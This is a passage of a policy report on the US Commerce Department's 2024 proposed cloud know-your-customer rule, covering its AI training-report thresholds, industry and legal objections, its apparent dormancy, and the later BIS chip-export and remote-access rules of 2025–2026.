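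Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register, contained an interim test that was harder to meet than BSA's. Until Commerce set its own conditions, a model would count only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. If each chip in the example had a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the 10,000 chips together would reach only 10^19, a tenth of the requirement. This run would reach BSA's threshold after 289 days but would never meet the order's interim test.

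The government has since tried a different kind of threshold. A 2026 executive order created a category of "covered frontier models", which officials would identify through a classified test of cyber capabilities, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight under that order as voluntary. Testing capabilities avoids the problem BSA raised with small but powerful models. But it would not have told a cloud provider which training runs to report, because officials can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists.

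### Reports limited to countries of concern

CCIA and its co-signatories suggested limiting the AI reports to customers from "countries of concern". They feared that reporting on customers from all foreign countries would damage relations with allies that rely on American cloud services. Under the draft, a provider would have to report a French or Japanese company training a sufficiently large model just as it would a Chinese one. They also wanted Commerce to separate AI reporting from customer identification and reconsider the reporting requirement with the industry.

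A narrower list of countries would reduce the number of reports and the diplomatic friction. It would also depart from Biden's order, which called for reports on foreign persons in general. It would work only if providers knew who was behind each account, because a company from a listed country could rent chips through a subsidiary or reseller in an allied one. To detect that, providers would need reliable ownership information, which is part of what the customer identification program would collect and what the same associations asked Commerce to reconsider.

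## The rule's legal basis and what became of it

The proposed rule rested on two executive orders. Trump's Executive Order 13984 was the basis for customer identification and the special measures, and Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the basis for the AI training reports and the reseller checks. The difference began to matter in January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order but left his own in place.

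### The emergency powers behind both orders

The proposal, which Justia (2024) reproduces, cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act and a statute that lets presidents delegate their powers. Neither president relied on a law about cloud computing. Under IEEPA, a president who has declared a national emergency can regulate many economic dealings with foreign countries and people. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021), in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, traced the emergency in this case to a declaration by Barack Obama on 1 April 2015, before either order. Presidents have to renew it every year, so Trump's order could lose its legal basis even if nobody revoked it.

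Commerce wrote the customer identification part of the rule first. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security regulation, the White House received a draft for review on 16 August 2023, more than ten weeks before Biden signed his AI order. That fall, the government's agenda of planned regulations described the proposal as implementing three sections of Trump's order. The draft also covered AI training by the time the White House approved it in January 2024.

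BSA asked Commerce to split the proposal back into two rules, because Trump's order dealt with misuse of cloud services and Biden's with oversight of legitimate AI training. Separate rules would also have been safer for Commerce, because if a court or a new president removed the legal basis for one, the other could have gone ahead unchanged.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

An agency normally answers legal objections when it publishes a final rule. Commerce is not known to have published one, so the proposed rule is the best evidence of its position.

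In its own comment, CCIA argued that the rule would exceed Commerce's authority in two ways. First, it said, the rule would in practice regulate American companies' sales to American customers, because providers would have to check everyone to find the foreigners. IEEPA covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and CCIA cited a 1981 Supreme Court decision, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, to show that purely domestic dealings fall outside it.

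The draft partly addresses CCIA's objection, because Americans' accounts fall outside the rule after the initial check. But the objection gets stronger the more proof a provider has to collect for that check. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, thought providers would effectively have to ask Americans for a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate, because foreign visitors can also get driver's licenses.

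That probably overstates the burden, because the draft counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, whatever their citizenship. But an American living abroad might well need such papers, and a provider that accepted too little proof could face penalties.

Second, CCIA argued that Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate information and informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". BIS had read its definition broadly enough to include content delivery networks and similar services. Customers use these services largely to move information, so CCIA thought Commerce would indirectly regulate the flow of information across borders.

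Commerce could have avoided much of this problem by following the definition's narrower wording. The argument is weaker for rented servers. A provider would have to record who rents a server, but the customer could still publish anything on it. A special measure that closed every account in a particular country would be harder to defend, because it would stop people there from publishing on American servers.

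CCIA also warned of conflicts with privacy law, including the laws of sixteen US states and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The state laws are the lesser problem, because a valid federal regulation generally overrides conflicting state law but not European law. European law requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and often to delete what they no longer use, while Commerce wanted providers to keep records for two years after an account closed. BSA suggested a maximum of 90 days, which would reduce the conflict but leave investigators much less time to find an attacker's records.

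### Customer records and the Stored Communications Act

The AI training reports raised a more serious legal problem. The Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that store or process data for the public may give the government their customers' records. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the Act's definition of these companies closely resembles the proposed rule's definition of a cloud provider, so most companies affected by the rule would also have to obey the Act.

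Under the act, the government generally needs a different legal document for each kind of record:

- a subpoena for basic subscriber information, such as names, addresses and payment details;
- a court order for other records about a customer that do not reveal the contents of communications;
- a warrant for the contents themselves.

A report on AI training would contain a lot of subscriber information. BSA argued that the details of the training run would need a court order or, if they revealed the substance of a communication, a warrant. Under the draft rule, a provider would have to send Commerce both the subscriber information and the training details within 15 days, without either.

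The act has exceptions, but they do not fit the reports well. One allows disclosure in an emergency, but the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that a declared national emergency would not qualify because the exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Another allows disclosure with consent. Providers could perhaps write that consent into their contracts, but a court might not accept consent that the government had made a condition of service.

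Commerce could still have argued that IEEPA overrides the act. The center thought this argument would fail because a general emergency law cannot displace detailed privacy rules. It cited an article in Lawfare by Robert Litt, a former general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado, who had handled law enforcement requests at Google. Both BSA and the center complained that the proposal did not account for the act.

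The center conceded that the record-keeping duty did not conflict with the act. Investigators would still need legal process to obtain those records, so the objection applied to the AI reports but not to customer identification.

The center wanted Commerce to drop the reports, limit them to companies the act doesn't cover, or explain in detail why they were lawful. Having foreign customers report directly to the government, as BSA suggested, would also avoid most of the conflict, since the act restricts disclosures by providers, not by customers.

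### What became of the proposal

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had told Commerce to require AI training reports. Commerce would find it hard to base those reports on Trump's 2021 order instead, because that order concerns attackers who misuse rented servers, and most foreign companies training AI models are ordinary customers. Commerce could argue that the reports cover only models that might help in cyberattacks, but that is an indirect link to the 2021 order.

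The reseller checks are easier to defend legally. The 2023 agenda entry described Trump's order as covering both providers and resellers, and Section 7 gives Commerce broad power to carry out the order's purposes.

Executive Order 13984 itself probably still stands. Biden left it in place when he revoked several of Trump's other orders in 2021, according to Chemical Facility Security News. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, asked the government to revise or rescind it, but there is no known revocation.

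There is also no known final rule or formal withdrawal as of December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from 18 March 2025. Later evidence comes from the government's regulatory agendas:

- Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed the bureau's main rules at the proposed, final and completed stages in spring 2025. The cloud rule was not among them.
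- Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarized a later agenda, including long-term and withdrawn rules, and did not mention it either. The law firm covered only rules that affect international trade.
- The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year named three priorities for BIS, which were AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones.

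The proposal is most likely dormant. None of these lists is complete enough to prove that Commerce has dropped the rule, but a final rule would have given every American cloud provider about a year to comply, and the trade press and law firms are unlikely to have missed it.

The spring 2025 list did include a proposed rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but that rule belongs to a separate program, which reviews technology from companies linked to foreign adversaries. The 2024 proposal was about risky customers rather than risky suppliers.

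No evidence connects AWS's comment to the outcome. AWS was one of about 500 commenters. The Biden administration had almost nine months after the comment deadline to finish the rule but did not, and Trump then revoked the order that called for the AI reports. Commerce has not publicly explained why it left customer identification unfinished.

### Controlling chips instead of identifying customers

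BIS meanwhile tried to control who could use advanced AI chips. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley described a gap in the bureau's export rules. The bureau concluded in 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally import a chip might therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

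In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country, and restricted exports of some AI models' weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule mainly governed where chips could go. Unlike the cloud proposal, it would not have required a provider to identify someone renting an ordinary server.

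BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 warning that companies might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider if they knew that one of the provider's customers would use the chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China. The guidance did not apply merely because a customer was foreign.

KYC checks returned in a narrower form in January 2026, when BIS began to consider exports of certain chips to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explained that exporters qualified for this review only if they met conditions that included KYC and remote-access safeguards. Two months later, Commerce withdrew a broader draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule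 That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The measure closest to the cloud proposal took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said it was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

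The full text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows the center will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The data center's operator needs a license if it later starts serving such customers. Chip exporters and data centers must check who owns or controls their customers. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use, is exempt.

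Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a rating of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips would reach the limit. Meeting Biden's interim test for AI reports would have taken 100,000 of them in one data center. The 2026 limit also applies to chips spread across linked data centers.

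| | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | All foreign customers | Companies tied to Macau or arms-embargoed countries |
| Computing | Any rented server | Large amounts of advanced chips |
| Main duty | Verify identity, keep records and report some AI training | Check ownership and obtain a license |
| Sellers | American providers and their foreign resellers | Anyone supplying covered chips to data centers abroad |
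| Status in December 2026 | Proposed | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The chip rule largely avoids the competitive problem AWS raised about the cloud proposal. A customer who leaves an American provider for a Malaysian one gains little if both use American chips, because the license requirement applies to the chips wherever they are. To avoid it, the customer would have to find a provider that uses non-American chips.

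But the rule does nothing about the problem Trump's 2021 order was meant to address, because an attacker who rents a few ordinary servers would stay far below the limit. The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, since it is an export control on data centers overseas. Commerce could have learned of such rentals from the AI reports proposed in 2024.

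Amazon's position on these chip measures is unconfirmed. The company has a commercial interest in the November rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. The exemption does not remove the separate license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.
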